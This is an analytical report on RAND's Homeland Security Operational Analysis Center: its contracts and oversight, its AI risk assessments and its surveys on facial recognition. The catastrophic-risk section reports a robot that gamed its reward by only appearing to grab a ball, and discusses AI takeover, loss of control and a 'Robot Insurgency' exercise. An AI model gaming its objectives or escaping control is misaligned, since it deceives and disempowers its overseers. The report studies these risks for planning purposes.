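# The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center and its research on AI threats

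## What the center is, who pays for it and how it chooses its work

The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC) is a research center that the nonprofit RAND Corporation runs for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Since 2016 it has studied topics that the department's offices request and pay for: disaster relief, border operations, hiring, purchasing and, to a small extent, artificial intelligence. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate sponsors the center and oversees its contract. Legally, HSOAC is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a research body that a US agency funds and an outside organization runs under contract to give the agency independent analysis.

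### The model and the contracts

An agency uses an FFRDC for long-term research needs that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. Section 305 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Under Secretary for Science and Technology, set up one or more FFRDCs. DHS has three: HSOAC, which produces studies and analysis; the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, which the nonprofit MITRE runs and which does engineering work; and a biodefense laboratory. DHS committed more than $3 billion to FFRDC contracts between 2004 and fiscal 2023, according to *Federal Research Centers* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

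The 2002 act also required DHS to create a Homeland Security Institute, and in 2004 Analytic Services Inc. won the contract to run it, the trade newspaper Defense Daily reported. The same company later ran the Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute, which HSOAC replaced, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Wins $495 Million DHS Support Contract*. RAND (2016) announced its selection on October 4, 2016, with a five-year contract worth up to $494.7 million and two companies, the University of Maryland and the University of Southern California as partners.

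RAND won that first contract in a competition. In 2022 DHS renewed it without a competition, for up to $495 million, and the new contract runs to March 23, 2027. Edwards (2022) reported that the center added personnel policy and disaster preparedness to its original seven focus areas at the renewal because demand for both had risen.

These figures are ceilings. HSOAC earns money only when DHS offices place orders under the contract, and it has never been guaranteed anything near $495 million.

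### HSOAC and the rest of RAND

RAND says it manages four FFRDCs, including HSOAC. The other three serve the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War: the Arroyo Center for the Army, Project AIR FORCE for the Air Force, and the National Defense Research Institute for the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff and others. Jamison (2026), in *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*, reported a single order to the National Defense Research Institute worth $452.5 million, close to HSOAC's five-year ceiling.

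HSOAC is part of RAND's Homeland Security Research Division, which also works for other federal, state and local bodies, US allies and private foundations, according to RAND's *About the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center*. A RAND report on AI and domestic security may therefore be HSOAC work, work the division did for another sponsor, or work from another part of RAND. The "About" page in each report names the sponsor and the unit that did the research.

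### How a study comes about

A study starts when a federal office has a research question and money to fund the work. The office is usually part of DHS, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical infrastructure. Occasionally it belongs to another federal department. The office appoints a program manager and sends a proposal to the FFRDC Program Management Office, a small unit of the Science and Technology Directorate. That unit conducts what DHS calls an appropriateness review, which checks, among other things, that the office lacks the staff and resources to do the work itself.

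If the proposal passes, the program manager sends a technical plan and a cost estimate to a procurement office, which issues a task order, a separately funded piece of work under the main contract. DHS repays RAND's costs and adds a fixed fee. RAND also has to agree to the work. RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center* (2024), the center's annual report for 2022–2023, describes the research as undertaken "by mutual consent".

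For the most part, HSOAC does not choose its own work. RAND can suggest topics in its regular meetings with DHS officials, and it can turn a topic down, but a study becomes an HSOAC task order only if an office will pay for it. The list of the center's AI studies therefore reflects what particular DHS offices wanted to know or what Congress told them to find out. A gap in the list doesn't necessarily mean that researchers thought the subject was unimportant.

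RAND then puts together a team. It has around 1,000 researchers and assigns them to projects across divisional lines, so an HSOAC report may have authors who spend most of their time on defense or health. Each project belongs to one of three research programs:

- Disaster Management and Resilience
- Infrastructure, Immigration, and Security Operations
- Management, Technology, and Capabilities

Teams can also use shared RAND facilities, including a nationally representative panel of more than 5,000 Americans who answer surveys online. The panel is useful because the center's studies include public-opinion surveys.

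RAND puts finished work through quality assurance, including peer review, then delivers what the task order specifies, such as a report, dataset or briefing. RAND's stated policy is to publish "whenever possible".

Most orders are small. Federal Compass' *Establish the New Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center* lists 20 orders from the first months of the 2022 contract, with commitments from $26,000 to $3.6 million. Half were for $1 million or less. The contract caps each order at $10 million. A FEMA order from September 2024 was worth up to $9.16 million, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts.

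### What DHS bought in fiscal 2023

The annual report breaks down the center's money for fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023) in three ways. The breakdowns by DHS component and by DHS mission both add up to $86.2 million. FEMA paid $37.1 million (43 percent) and the Science and Technology Directorate paid $22.2 million. CISA, the client one might expect to care most about AI attacks on infrastructure, paid $5.3 million. GAO's figure for the year, from federal procurement data, is $85.6 million, so the total looks sound.

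The third breakdown is by focus area, HSOAC's classification of its studies, and this is the only one that mentions AI.

| Focus area | What the studies do | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational studies | Analyze the workforce and measure performance | $27,692,723 |
| Operational studies | Evaluate and simulate DHS operations | $27,692,723 |
| Acquisition studies | Support decisions on major purchases | $12,827,693 |
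| Research and development studies | Strengthen DHS's own research | $10,975,213 |
| Threat and opportunity studies | Support the planning of DHS missions | $8,557,723 |
| Regulatory, doctrine and policy studies | Estimate the effects of changed rules | $4,948,484 |
| Preparedness, response and recovery | Help people before, during and after disasters | $3,267,834 |
| Innovation and technology acceleration | Assess AI, drones, 5G, facial recognition and other technology | $2,650,993 |
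| Personnel policy and management | Study recruitment, training and retention | $2,356,864 |

This list adds up to $101.0 million, almost $15 million more than the other two, and its top two lines are identical to the dollar, so one of those lines is probably a copying error. If so, and if the true total is $86.2 million, the correct entry would be about $12.9 million.

"Innovation and technology acceleration" received $2.65 million, about 3 percent of the component total. This figure doesn't measure HSOAC's spending on AI, because it includes drones, 5G and several other technologies and omits AI work booked elsewhere. The focus areas track subject matter only loosely. The mission breakdown puts $44.1 million under preparedness and resilience, but the preparedness focus area has only $3.3 million, so most disaster work must be booked under headings such as organizational or operational studies.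 An assessment of how terrorists might use AI could also be booked under threat studies. The 3 percent supports only the weaker claim that promoting and assessing new technology as such was a minor part of HSOAC's work that year.

RAND published these figures in September 2024 and appears not to have issued a later annual report.

### Cuts in 2025 and the end of the current contract

Several of the center's clients lost staff in 2025. DHS cut 405 employees in February, including more than 200 at FEMA, more than 130 at CISA and 10 at the Science and Technology Directorate, according to BizPac Review (2025). More layoffs followed at CISA in October, and Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reported that they targeted staff in the agency's Infrastructure Security division, among others.

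At least one HSOAC study was also cancelled. In August 2024, CISA ordered an analysis of climate risk to critical national functions, worth up to $2.6 million. According to HigherGov, CISA ended the order in February 2025 with about half the money unspent, and the order later appeared on the termination list of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body.

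Other HSOAC work went ahead. HigherGov lists an HSOAC order from the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings, with a note claiming an exception from the DOGE executive order. It also lists an order of up to $1.5 million from the Science and Technology Directorate in June 2025 and one of up to $1.7 million from DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office that September. RAND cut more than 11 percent of its workforce in October 2025, according to Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, but it gave no reason, and nothing ties the layoffs to HSOAC in particular.

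It is hard to say whether orders fell overall, because neither RAND nor GAO appears to have published an annual total for any year after fiscal 2023. HigherGov shows that by late February 2025, DHS had used 43 percent of the contract ceiling, with 58 percent of the contract period gone. That slow pace mostly reflects the years before the cuts.

The contract ends on March 23, 2027, and as of early December 2026 DHS does not appear to have announced a successor contract or opened bidding for one. DHS rules call for a comprehensive review of each center in the fourth year of a five-year contract. The Under Secretary uses that review to decide whether to keep the operator, hold a new competition or close the center. HSOAC's review was due in fiscal 2026, which ended in September.

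The closest precedent is MITRE's engineering center. Its previous contract was due to end in March 2025, and the notice that MITRE would stay on came in January 2026. That notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute*, lists border security and immigration enforcement first among the center's priorities. According to HigherGov, the new contract ceiling is $400 million, down from $1.42 billion. This is only one case, but if DHS treats HSOAC the same way, RAND would keep the center on a smaller scale, and the prospects for its AI research would be less certain.

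### Independence and oversight

Congress authorized these centers to give DHS independent analysis, but the department has a lot of control over their work. A DHS office picks the question, pays for the research and can keep the result from the public. Before a comprehensive review, for example, each center writes up about a dozen task orders that show its best work. GAO could describe MITRE's examples but not HSOAC's, which were either law-enforcement sensitive or not approved for public release.

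RAND replies by pointing to its quality standards and its policy of publishing. It warns clients in its annual report, "We might not tell you what you want to hear." Peer review gives some protection against slanted analysis, and publication lets outsiders check the methods of the studies that are released. Neither affects which questions are studied. Outsiders can judge the reasoning in each of HSOAC's published AI reports but cannot know how those reports compare with the unpublished ones.

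DHS checks the centers' independence through a survey that the program manager fills in at the end of each task order. The survey scores the researchers on 11 measures, one of which is objectivity and independence, so the client who bought the study rates the researchers' independence from the client. The Program Management Office bases its annual assessments on these surveys alone and uses the assessments in the review that decides whether the center continues.

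GAO found that the surveys had become a weak basis for the assessments. For HSOAC, program managers returned all 32 surveys in fiscal 2019, but only 18 of 31 in 2021 and 25 of 54 in 2023. (GAO gives the last rate as 43 percent, but its counts give 46.) DHS had not examined whether managers who did not respond were less satisfied than those who did. From fiscal 2022, it also stopped analyzing the written comments in full, so the assessments no longer explained why scores fell short. DHS had not shared the assessments for fiscal 2020 to 2022 with the centers' leaders, though its own directive requires this.

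Another concern was that the Science and Technology Directorate could approve an FFRDC study of something another office was already researching. Five DHS components have their own research budgets and do not have to tell the directorate what they spend them on.

GAO's most important finding for judging HSOAC's influence is that DHS was not keeping track of how its agencies used the research they received. GAO examined 118 of the 732 task orders that DHS had placed with the two centers between September 2014 and February 2023, and interviewed 17 program managers. Only one had discussed with the Program Management Office how his agency used the results. Most of what that office heard was positive, because the centers chose their own success stories and the office asked DHS components for more success stories. The sample was not statistically representative and covered MITRE's center as well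 as RAND's, so it cannot show how often HSOAC reports go unused.

GAO made eight recommendations, and DHS accepted all of them. Among other things, DHS promised to report survey response rates and the risk of bias in HSOAC's 2026 review. The last recommendation was to look at how offices use a range of results, including failures. DHS asked GAO to close it because DHS already reviewed task orders with the centers. GAO refused because those reviews tracked the progress of ongoing work.

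## Risk assessments built on literature and expert judgment

HSOAC's two broadest studies of AI, both from 2024, use published work and the researchers' own judgment, not new data, to assess what could go wrong, how soon and how badly. One covers AI in critical infrastructure over ten years. The other covers AI alongside five other threats to civilization, including nuclear war and pandemics, over thirty years.

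### The Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis series

The infrastructure study belongs to a series on how new technologies could affect DHS's missions. The reports share a title, *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, and a method. The analysts first judge technology availability, meaning how soon people can use a technology in practice. They consider five factors, listed in NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), a summary by a standards body for libraries and publishers:

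- scientific and technical maturity, or how well the technology works
- use case, demand and market forces, or who wants it and will pay for it
- resources, such as money, computing power and skilled staff
- policy, legal, ethical and regulatory limits
- accessibility, or how easily people can get hold of it

The analysts then write scenarios and assess the threat, vulnerability and consequence in each. If a criminal group uses AI to break into a city's water plant, for example, the group's skills and intentions are the threat, the plant's exposed control system is the vulnerability, and the loss of clean water is the consequence. A single rating of an AI tool's availability can hide a difference between attackers and defenders, because a law that stops a utility from using the tool will do little to stop a criminal.

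Two other reports in RAND's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* series, both from 2024, cover biology and drones. Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy assessed the risk of a pandemic from an engineered virus. The drone report covers intelligent swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another. It gives separate assessments for the next three years, three to five years and five to ten years, and describes drones as both a current and a growing threat.

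Events have supported at least part of that judgment. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap, expendable unmanned vehicles now make a new style of warfare possible. But a large swarm isn't necessarily an intelligent one, so this is stronger evidence that drones are easy to get than that they coordinate well.

### AI and critical infrastructure

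Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy wrote the AI report in HSOAC's Management, Technology, and Capabilities program, and RAND published it in April 2024. The 22-page report draws on research about smart cities, which use sensors, networks and software to run services such as transport and energy.

Gerstein and Leidy considered how operators use AI to monitor and control infrastructure and how adversaries use it to attack infrastructure. For example, a power company can use AI to predict demand, but the extra connected devices give hackers more ways in. Attackers can use AI to find weak points in a network or to write malware that antivirus scanners miss. Both examples come from prog.world's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, a secondhand account of the report.

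Gerstein and Leidy's main findings are broad. They expected AI to spread through society, including critical infrastructure, and to face the same problems as other information technology, such as cybersecurity and data protection. They expected its progress to depend on access to data and on advances in computing, semiconductors, robotics, machine learning and language processing.

The expectation that AI would spread into infrastructure has held up. Two years later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly warned that AI and existing infrastructure increasingly depend on each other, which exposes both to more attacks (ARI, 2026). The underlying point is hard to dispute, although ARI has a reason to stress the danger because it wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector.

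The report's forecast of AI progress has proved much less accurate. Gerstein and Leidy divided AI into artificial narrow intelligence, which is limited to particular tasks; artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most tasks; and artificial superintelligence. They predicted that AI would "very likely" still be narrow after ten years.

Today's general-purpose models do not fit the narrow category. By late 2026 a single commercial model can write software, prove theorems, interpret images and analyze scientific data. Whether such a model counts as AGI is a harder question. HSOAC's other 2024 study gives a fuller definition to test it against. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, describe AGI as systems that do three things:

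- match or exceed people across a broad class of cognitive tasks
- handle problems quite unlike those their creators anticipated
- carry knowledge from one context to another

The best current models clearly meet the first condition in mathematics and programming. They have also solved research problems that were open when HSOAC published the definition, which is good evidence that they meet the second and third. They are less dependable in open-ended work, where nobody can quickly check the answer, and a language model alone cannot do physical work. Someone who reads the definition strictly could therefore deny that they match people across *most* tasks.

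The forecast runs to 2034, but if AI has already stopped being narrow, it is unlikely to become narrow again by then. The "narrow" category was a poor fit even in 2024. Willis and colleagues describe large language models as general in purpose and adaptable to many tasks, but write on the next page that existing AI systems produce outputs for a single cognitive domain.

The mistake matters most when assessing the threat. An attacker with narrow tools has to find the target, write the malicious code and adapt when something fails. A general-purpose system can do much of this in sequence, so an attack requires fewer skilled people. The vulnerabilities in a power grid may be much the same either way. One remedy is to assess several possible futures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the same division into threat, vulnerability and consequence but considers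 three views of where AI is heading.

### The law behind the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022, led to HSOAC's larger study. The act, now part of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

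The Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress a report on these risks, prepared in coordination with the head of FEMA. The first was due within a year, by December 23, 2023, and another is due every ten years. Each report must include:

- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately
- similar estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
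- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years
- an explanation of what limits the assessment and how research could help

The act also requires a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe, including one that disables critical infrastructure for a long time.

The act refers to "emerging technologies" and does not name AI. HSOAC took the phrase to mean AI and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate sponsored the work, and researchers in HSOAC's Disaster Management and Resilience Program carried it out. RAND announced the result in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* on October 31, 2024.

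The team searched research databases for unclassified literature and asked the same questions about all six threats. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability, and loss of human capability, such as health or control over one's surroundings. Looking beyond deaths was sensible because AI could do great damage to institutions without killing many people. Relying on published literature was riskier because such literature lags behind the newest AI systems and leaves out companies' unpublished tests.

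| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data or rigorous modeling | Increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | Object about 3,000 m wide: once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
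| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur, weak on timing and global effects | Constant |

The summary table in the last chapter lists the risk from AI as "increasing." According to the text beside the table, however, the uncertainties make it difficult to determine with any confidence how the risk will change. Both could be true if "increasing" is only a best guess, but someone who read only the table would not know how weak a guess it is.

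### Why the authors avoid probabilities

Willis and colleagues did not center their assessment on probabilities, partly because they lacked evidence. AI risk is new, and they doubted that even a structured survey of experts would produce estimates they could trust. They expected to have low confidence in estimates from any source "for the foreseeable future".

Their other reason is that the six threats arise in very different ways. Supervolcanic eruptions result from geological processes that people cannot influence, while the danger from AI depends on what people build and how they use it. A ranking by probability would hide those differences. The authors instead describe how each threat could cause harm, so that planners can see where to intervene.

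This does not fully meet Congress's requirements. The "reasonably feasible and credible" exception covers estimates for individual threats but not the required estimate of total risk, which is missing from the list of tasks the authors set themselves.

Other researchers think AI risk can be put into numbers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose adapting an engineering method for estimating how likely different failures are. They argue that current AI assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. This criticism is fair for any assessment based on judgment, because an analyst who avoids numbers still has to decide which dangers deserve attention. The Government Accountability Office raised a related concern about DHS guidance in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

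RAND has collected probabilities for narrower questions. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people made 327 forecasts about attacks on infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. The question has a deadline and a yes-or-no answer, so researchers can check who was right, but they can't check a 30-year forecast of global catastrophe in time for the result to be useful.

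Willis later made more use of experts. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) used experts' judgments to demonstrate what they call a transparent, repeatable method for assessing technology. This is compatible with the earlier caution, since experts can judge how mature a technology is without knowing how likely someone is to misuse it.

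### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop wrote the AI chapter. Their main claim is that AI differs from the other five threats because it has no physical effect of its own. An asteroid destroys things by hitting them, whereas AI makes other dangers more likely or more severe. This can happen when someone uses AI to cause harm or when an AI system in an important role does something its operators did not want.

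Kalra and Lathrop identify several weaknesses behind these dangers. AI can give malicious people information they lacked. It can also pursue the wrong goal. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand when a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball, and it learned to hover in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grab the ball. Systems can also fail on unfamiliar data. Facial-analysis programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Attackers can exploit such failures, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car doesn't recognize it. Operators may not notice errors, and retraining a model may hide a fault without removing it.

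The chapter then applies these weaknesses to five kinds of catastrophe.

Kalra and Lathrop think the least likely way for AI to cause a nuclear war is for a system to launch a weapon by itself. They worry more about a system that wrongly reports an incoming strike and leads a human to retaliate. A government might also start a war because it trusts AI to find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons.

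For pandemics, the concern is that AI could help someone design a dangerous agent. The chapter cites researchers who changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity, after which it generated candidate chemical weapons. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so this is only indirect evidence about pandemics. The chapter also notes that an attacker would still need equipment and skill to make the substance.

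AI could damage the environment by maximizing farm output or finding mining sites without accounting for the harm to forests and water. Kalra and Lathrop judge that AI is about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are to cause one, a likelihood they say "seems high as it is".

The fourth kind is failures in economic, political and infrastructure systems. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day, and Kalra and Lathrop suggest that AI could cause larger losses faster than people could stop them. An attacker could also cause power outages by sending customers fake discount offers that shift their electricity use into peak hours. Kalra and Lathrop think that whether such disruptions become global will depend on how weak and interconnected the systems already are.

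The last is human disempowerment, in which people lose control to AI. The chapter mostly covers a takeover by a superintelligent system, with less attention to a slower loss of control. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the report's general chapters, said at a RAND event that AI might be a "slow-moving catastrophe" that gradually weakens institutions and people's control over their lives. This slower version fits the report's category of reduced human capability and would not require superintelligence.

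### The 30-year verdict

Kalra and Lathrop call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the important factors interact, what probabilities to assign or how to value the outcomes. They find little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling, and conclude that there is "simply inadequate evidence" that the dynamics AI adds would lead to global catastrophic risks within the 30 years the report covers. They also find "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could occur in that time.

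The general verdict is defensible as a description of the published evidence in 2024. Nobody had observed a global AI catastrophe, and many of the proposed paths to one had gaps. Kalra and Lathrop reasonably ask what a very capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe. An agency that accepted every imaginable story as a risk could not set priorities.

A lack of evidence for a catastrophe is weak evidence against one, especially when the threat is new. Past data could not have shown how people would fare alongside machines that did not yet exist. If the likelihood of catastrophe is deeply uncertain, planners cannot treat the next 30 years as safe.

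The statement about takeover is the weakest part. Its footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models' "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, are a mirage. But an AI system would not need to be conscious to take control, and gradual improvement could still lead to very capable systems.

The chapter also reports surveys in which respondents saw some risk. In 2016 and again in 2022, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 found 2 percent. These questions had no 30-year limit. In a study with a comparable limit, 80 people put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent. Only 32 of them had expertise in AI, and many had a background in studying existential risk, so they may have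 been more worried than most. Even so, an agency would not normally ignore a 5 percent chance of global catastrophe.

AI progress since 2024 has weakened the case for dismissing a takeover in the 30 years to 2054. Models now carry out long tasks with little supervision, which makes highly capable AI more plausible within that period. But this progress does not show how often such systems would escape control or how much harm they would do if they did, so the likelihood of a catastrophe remains uncertain.

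### Planning for a response

Willis and colleagues use a table to list ways to prevent each threat, interrupt it, limit the damage, and respond and recover. For AI, these include developing safe systems, pausing development, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions and retaining the ability to undo changes. The AI entry for limiting the damage is blank. The entry for response and recovery is "not applicable" because they thought the possible paths and outcomes were too uncertain.

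This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. If AI mainly makes existing dangers worse, many existing responses should still help. The same table recommends stockpiles of food and medical supplies for nuclear war and faster development of medical countermeasures for pandemics. People would need these whether or not AI had helped cause the disaster. The final chapter recommends investing in civil defense and social resilience because they would help against many threats, possibly all six.

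RAND researchers working outside HSOAC have since planned for AI emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which AI takes control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. Participants wanted the ability to analyze AI and cyber incidents quickly, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis. Boudreaux had also worked on the 2024 assessment. DHS did not commission the exercise, which RAND paid for from its own income and gifts.

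The exercise shows that people can identify useful preparations for a robot insurgency without knowing its probability or exact cause. It doesn't show that such an insurgency is likely, because the organizers chose the scenario. RAND published another report in July 2025 on emergency preparedness for a loss of control over AI. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) recommended more wargames and stronger infrastructure. Brian Jackson of RAND argued in July 2026 for building resilience, modeled on civil defense and the preparations for terrorism after the September 11 attacks.

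*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (March 2026) deals more with prevention. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US experts which measures could best reduce the probability of catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Answers from 24 people can help identify promising policies but cannot measure how well those policies would work.

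HSOAC's assessments have a similar use. They give planners an organized list of ways AI could cause harm to turn into exercises, safeguards and response plans. They do not provide measured likelihoods, and combining their figures can mislead. A supereruption once every 15,000 years means a chance of about 0.2 percent over 30 years, while the 80-person study put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent. Geologists based the first number on traces of past eruptions, while the second summarizes opinions about something that has never happened, so the two numbers do not show that AI is 25 times as dangerous.

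## Surveys, experiments and case studies on public trust, AI purchasing, deepfakes and elections

HSOAC's risk assessments relied on published work, but the center has also collected new evidence by asking Americans what they think of DHS using AI. Its main survey, of 2,841 adults, measured support for and opposition to 14 uses of facial recognition. Much less information is public about how DHS buys AI. RAND's 2022 study of deepfakes draws on experiments that other researchers ran.

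### Why DHS wanted a survey

DHS had met public resistance before, most visibly when it introduced automated body scanners at airports. Kathleen Deloughery, a program manager in the Science and Technology Directorate, said in Nextgov's *DHS Researching Public Perception of Facial Recognition and AI Use* (2021) that deploying a technology successfully depends on understanding how people see its risks and benefits. DHS wrote in its official notice of the survey, *Public Perceptions of Emerging Technology* (2021), that understanding these views and designing technology in response to them is "critical in gaining public support".

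The ACLU (2021), a civil liberties group, objected to that aim. It argued that DHS already had ample evidence of the harm from facial recognition, including false arrests and higher error rates for Black people, women and children. It also argued that better accuracy would not remove the danger of mass surveillance. It dismissed the planned results as "self-justifying survey data" and told DHS to stop expanding its use of the technology.

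The ACLU is right that popularity cannot settle a question about rights. A nationally representative sample also includes few of the people DHS's tools affect most, such as asylum seekers. But a survey can show how common an opinion is, which news reports and expert testimony cannot, and not all of the results were favorable to DHS.

### How the researchers measured opinion

The researchers wrote the AI survey in 2020, according to RAND's *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence for Homeland Security* (2024), and the Science and Technology Directorate sponsored it. They asked about four technologies:

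- facial recognition
- license-plate readers
- risk-assessment tools, which predict how likely an event is
- location data from mobile phones

The survey had 2,841 respondents from the American Life Panel, RAND's online survey panel. RAND recruits its members by random selection instead of taking whoever volunteers, which makes the panel much better than an open web poll for estimating national opinion. The margin of error is about two percentage points, or somewhat more after the usual statistical weighting.

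The date of the survey is unclear. Douglas Yeung and Benjamin Boudreaux, two of its authors, put it in 2021 in RAND's *Americans Need to Know How the Government Will Use AI* (2024). But federal law requires the White House budget office to approve such surveys, and DHS was still taking public comments on this one until December 6, 2021. Yeung and Boudreaux also write that approval took 15 months, and that large language models had "burst onto the scene" by then. This suggests that people answered in 2022 or later. Either way, the survey has no questions about chatbots.

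A separate project studied opinion about 5G mobile networks. Across the two projects, researchers used focus groups, interviews, workshops, and social network and lexical analysis, according to RAND's *Public Perceptions of Emerging Technologies*. Social network analysis maps the connections between people or accounts, and lexical analysis examines the words they use; together they can help trace how a rumor spreads. The program for a January 2023 workshop, RAND's *5G Technology and the Effects of Public Perception* (2023), included a talk on conspiracy theories about 5G. These methods are good for finding out why people distrust a technology, but a few focus groups cannot measure how common that distrust is.

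The two projects gave DHS 17 key findings and 13 recommendations, according to HSOAC's *2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024).

### Which uses people support

Boudreaux, Yeung and colleagues (2024) published percentages for facial recognition, the technology that interested DHS most, in *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence*. They told respondents that the government might use the technology in many ways "to safeguard the American people", then asked how much respondents supported each use.

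| Use of facial recognition | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an adult victim of a crime | 82% | 4% |
| Identify a child victim of a crime | 82% | 5% |
| Identify a suspect of a crime | 79% | 6% |
| Identify visitors to government buildings | 65% | 14% |
| Screen large public events for suspected terrorists | 61% | 15% |
| Identify students, professors or visitors at colleges | 56% | 23% |
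| Identify students, teachers or visitors at schools | 56% | 23% |
| Identify airport travelers | 53% | 17% |
| Identify people suspected of immigration violations | 42% | 30% |
| Identify people at voting locations | 37% | 42% |
| Identify people at protests and demonstrations | 33% | 39% |
| Identify people in public spaces such as parks or stadiums | 33% | 38% |
| Determine whether someone is telling the truth | 29% | 37% |
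| Determine whether someone appears likely to commit a crime | 23% | 47% |

More people opposed than supported each of the last five uses, though no use was opposed by a majority. People mostly accepted facial recognition when officials were solving a crime or guarding a building. They were warier of scanning crowds and of software that is supposed to detect a person's honesty or intentions. Polling places were an exception, perhaps because people worry that identification there could discourage voting.

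The opening phrase about safeguarding Americans probably raised support, because it gave people a reason to say yes before they had read any of the uses. Giving a random half of the panel a neutral version would show how much the phrase raised support.

Support also depends on how a survey describes the use. Only 33 percent supported identifying people in parks or stadiums, but 61 percent supported screening large public events for suspected terrorists. Both uses could involve the same cameras and crowd. Similarly, Pew Research Center (2019) found that 59 percent considered it acceptable for police to use facial recognition to assess security threats in public spaces. An agency could therefore get a more favorable poll result by mentioning a threat in the question.

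Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that support depends more on how a technology is used than on which technology it is, because people gave similar answers about all four technologies. The wide range in the table supports the claim that use matters. The comparison between technologies is less certain because the same people answered all the questions, in a survey that DHS expected to take 12 minutes, and some may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent or to save time.

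### Risks, safeguards and trust

Three-quarters of respondents agreed that the government's use of facial recognition had risks, and two-thirds agreed that it had benefits. About half thought the benefits outweighed the risks and about 40 percent gave neutral or ambiguous answers, so no more than about a tenth disagreed. These results are more favorable than the paper's description of public perceptions as "generally poor — or neutral".

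Twenty-nine percent said they trusted DHS to use facial recognition, and fewer than 25 percent trusted the federal government as a whole. Some of the remaining 71 percent in the DHS figure may have been undecided rather than distrustful.

The authors recommend that DHS engage with undecided people before it deploys a technology. In their RAND commentary, Yeung and Boudreaux call these people "swing" Americans and say they think many are open to persuasion. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Some people who answer neutrally may have no interest in the subject, or may object strongly once cameras reach their own neighborhood. Researchers could test whether engagement works by giving randomly chosen people information about a planned use and its safeguards, then comparing their views with everyone else's.

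Respondents wanted many safeguards. The table gives the share who rated each requirement very or somewhat important.

| Requirement for using facial recognition | Important |
|---|---|
| Special training | 89% |
| Information about how the government will use it | 88% |
| Secure storage of images | 86% |
| A court order for certain uses | 82% |
| Destruction of images no longer needed | 79% |
| Consent before sharing images | 78% |
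| Regular audits | 72% |
| Consent before collecting images | 66% |
| A right to opt out | 60% |

Boudreaux and colleagues write that less than 10 percent rated any requirement unimportant, but they report 12 percent for the right to opt out.

People also rated security and accuracy (both 93 percent) above speed (75 percent) and convenience (66 percent). The order is more informative than the high scores, because people can agree that accuracy matters without giving anything up. Asking them to choose between a shorter airport line and a stricter limit on storing their photograph would reveal more about their priorities.

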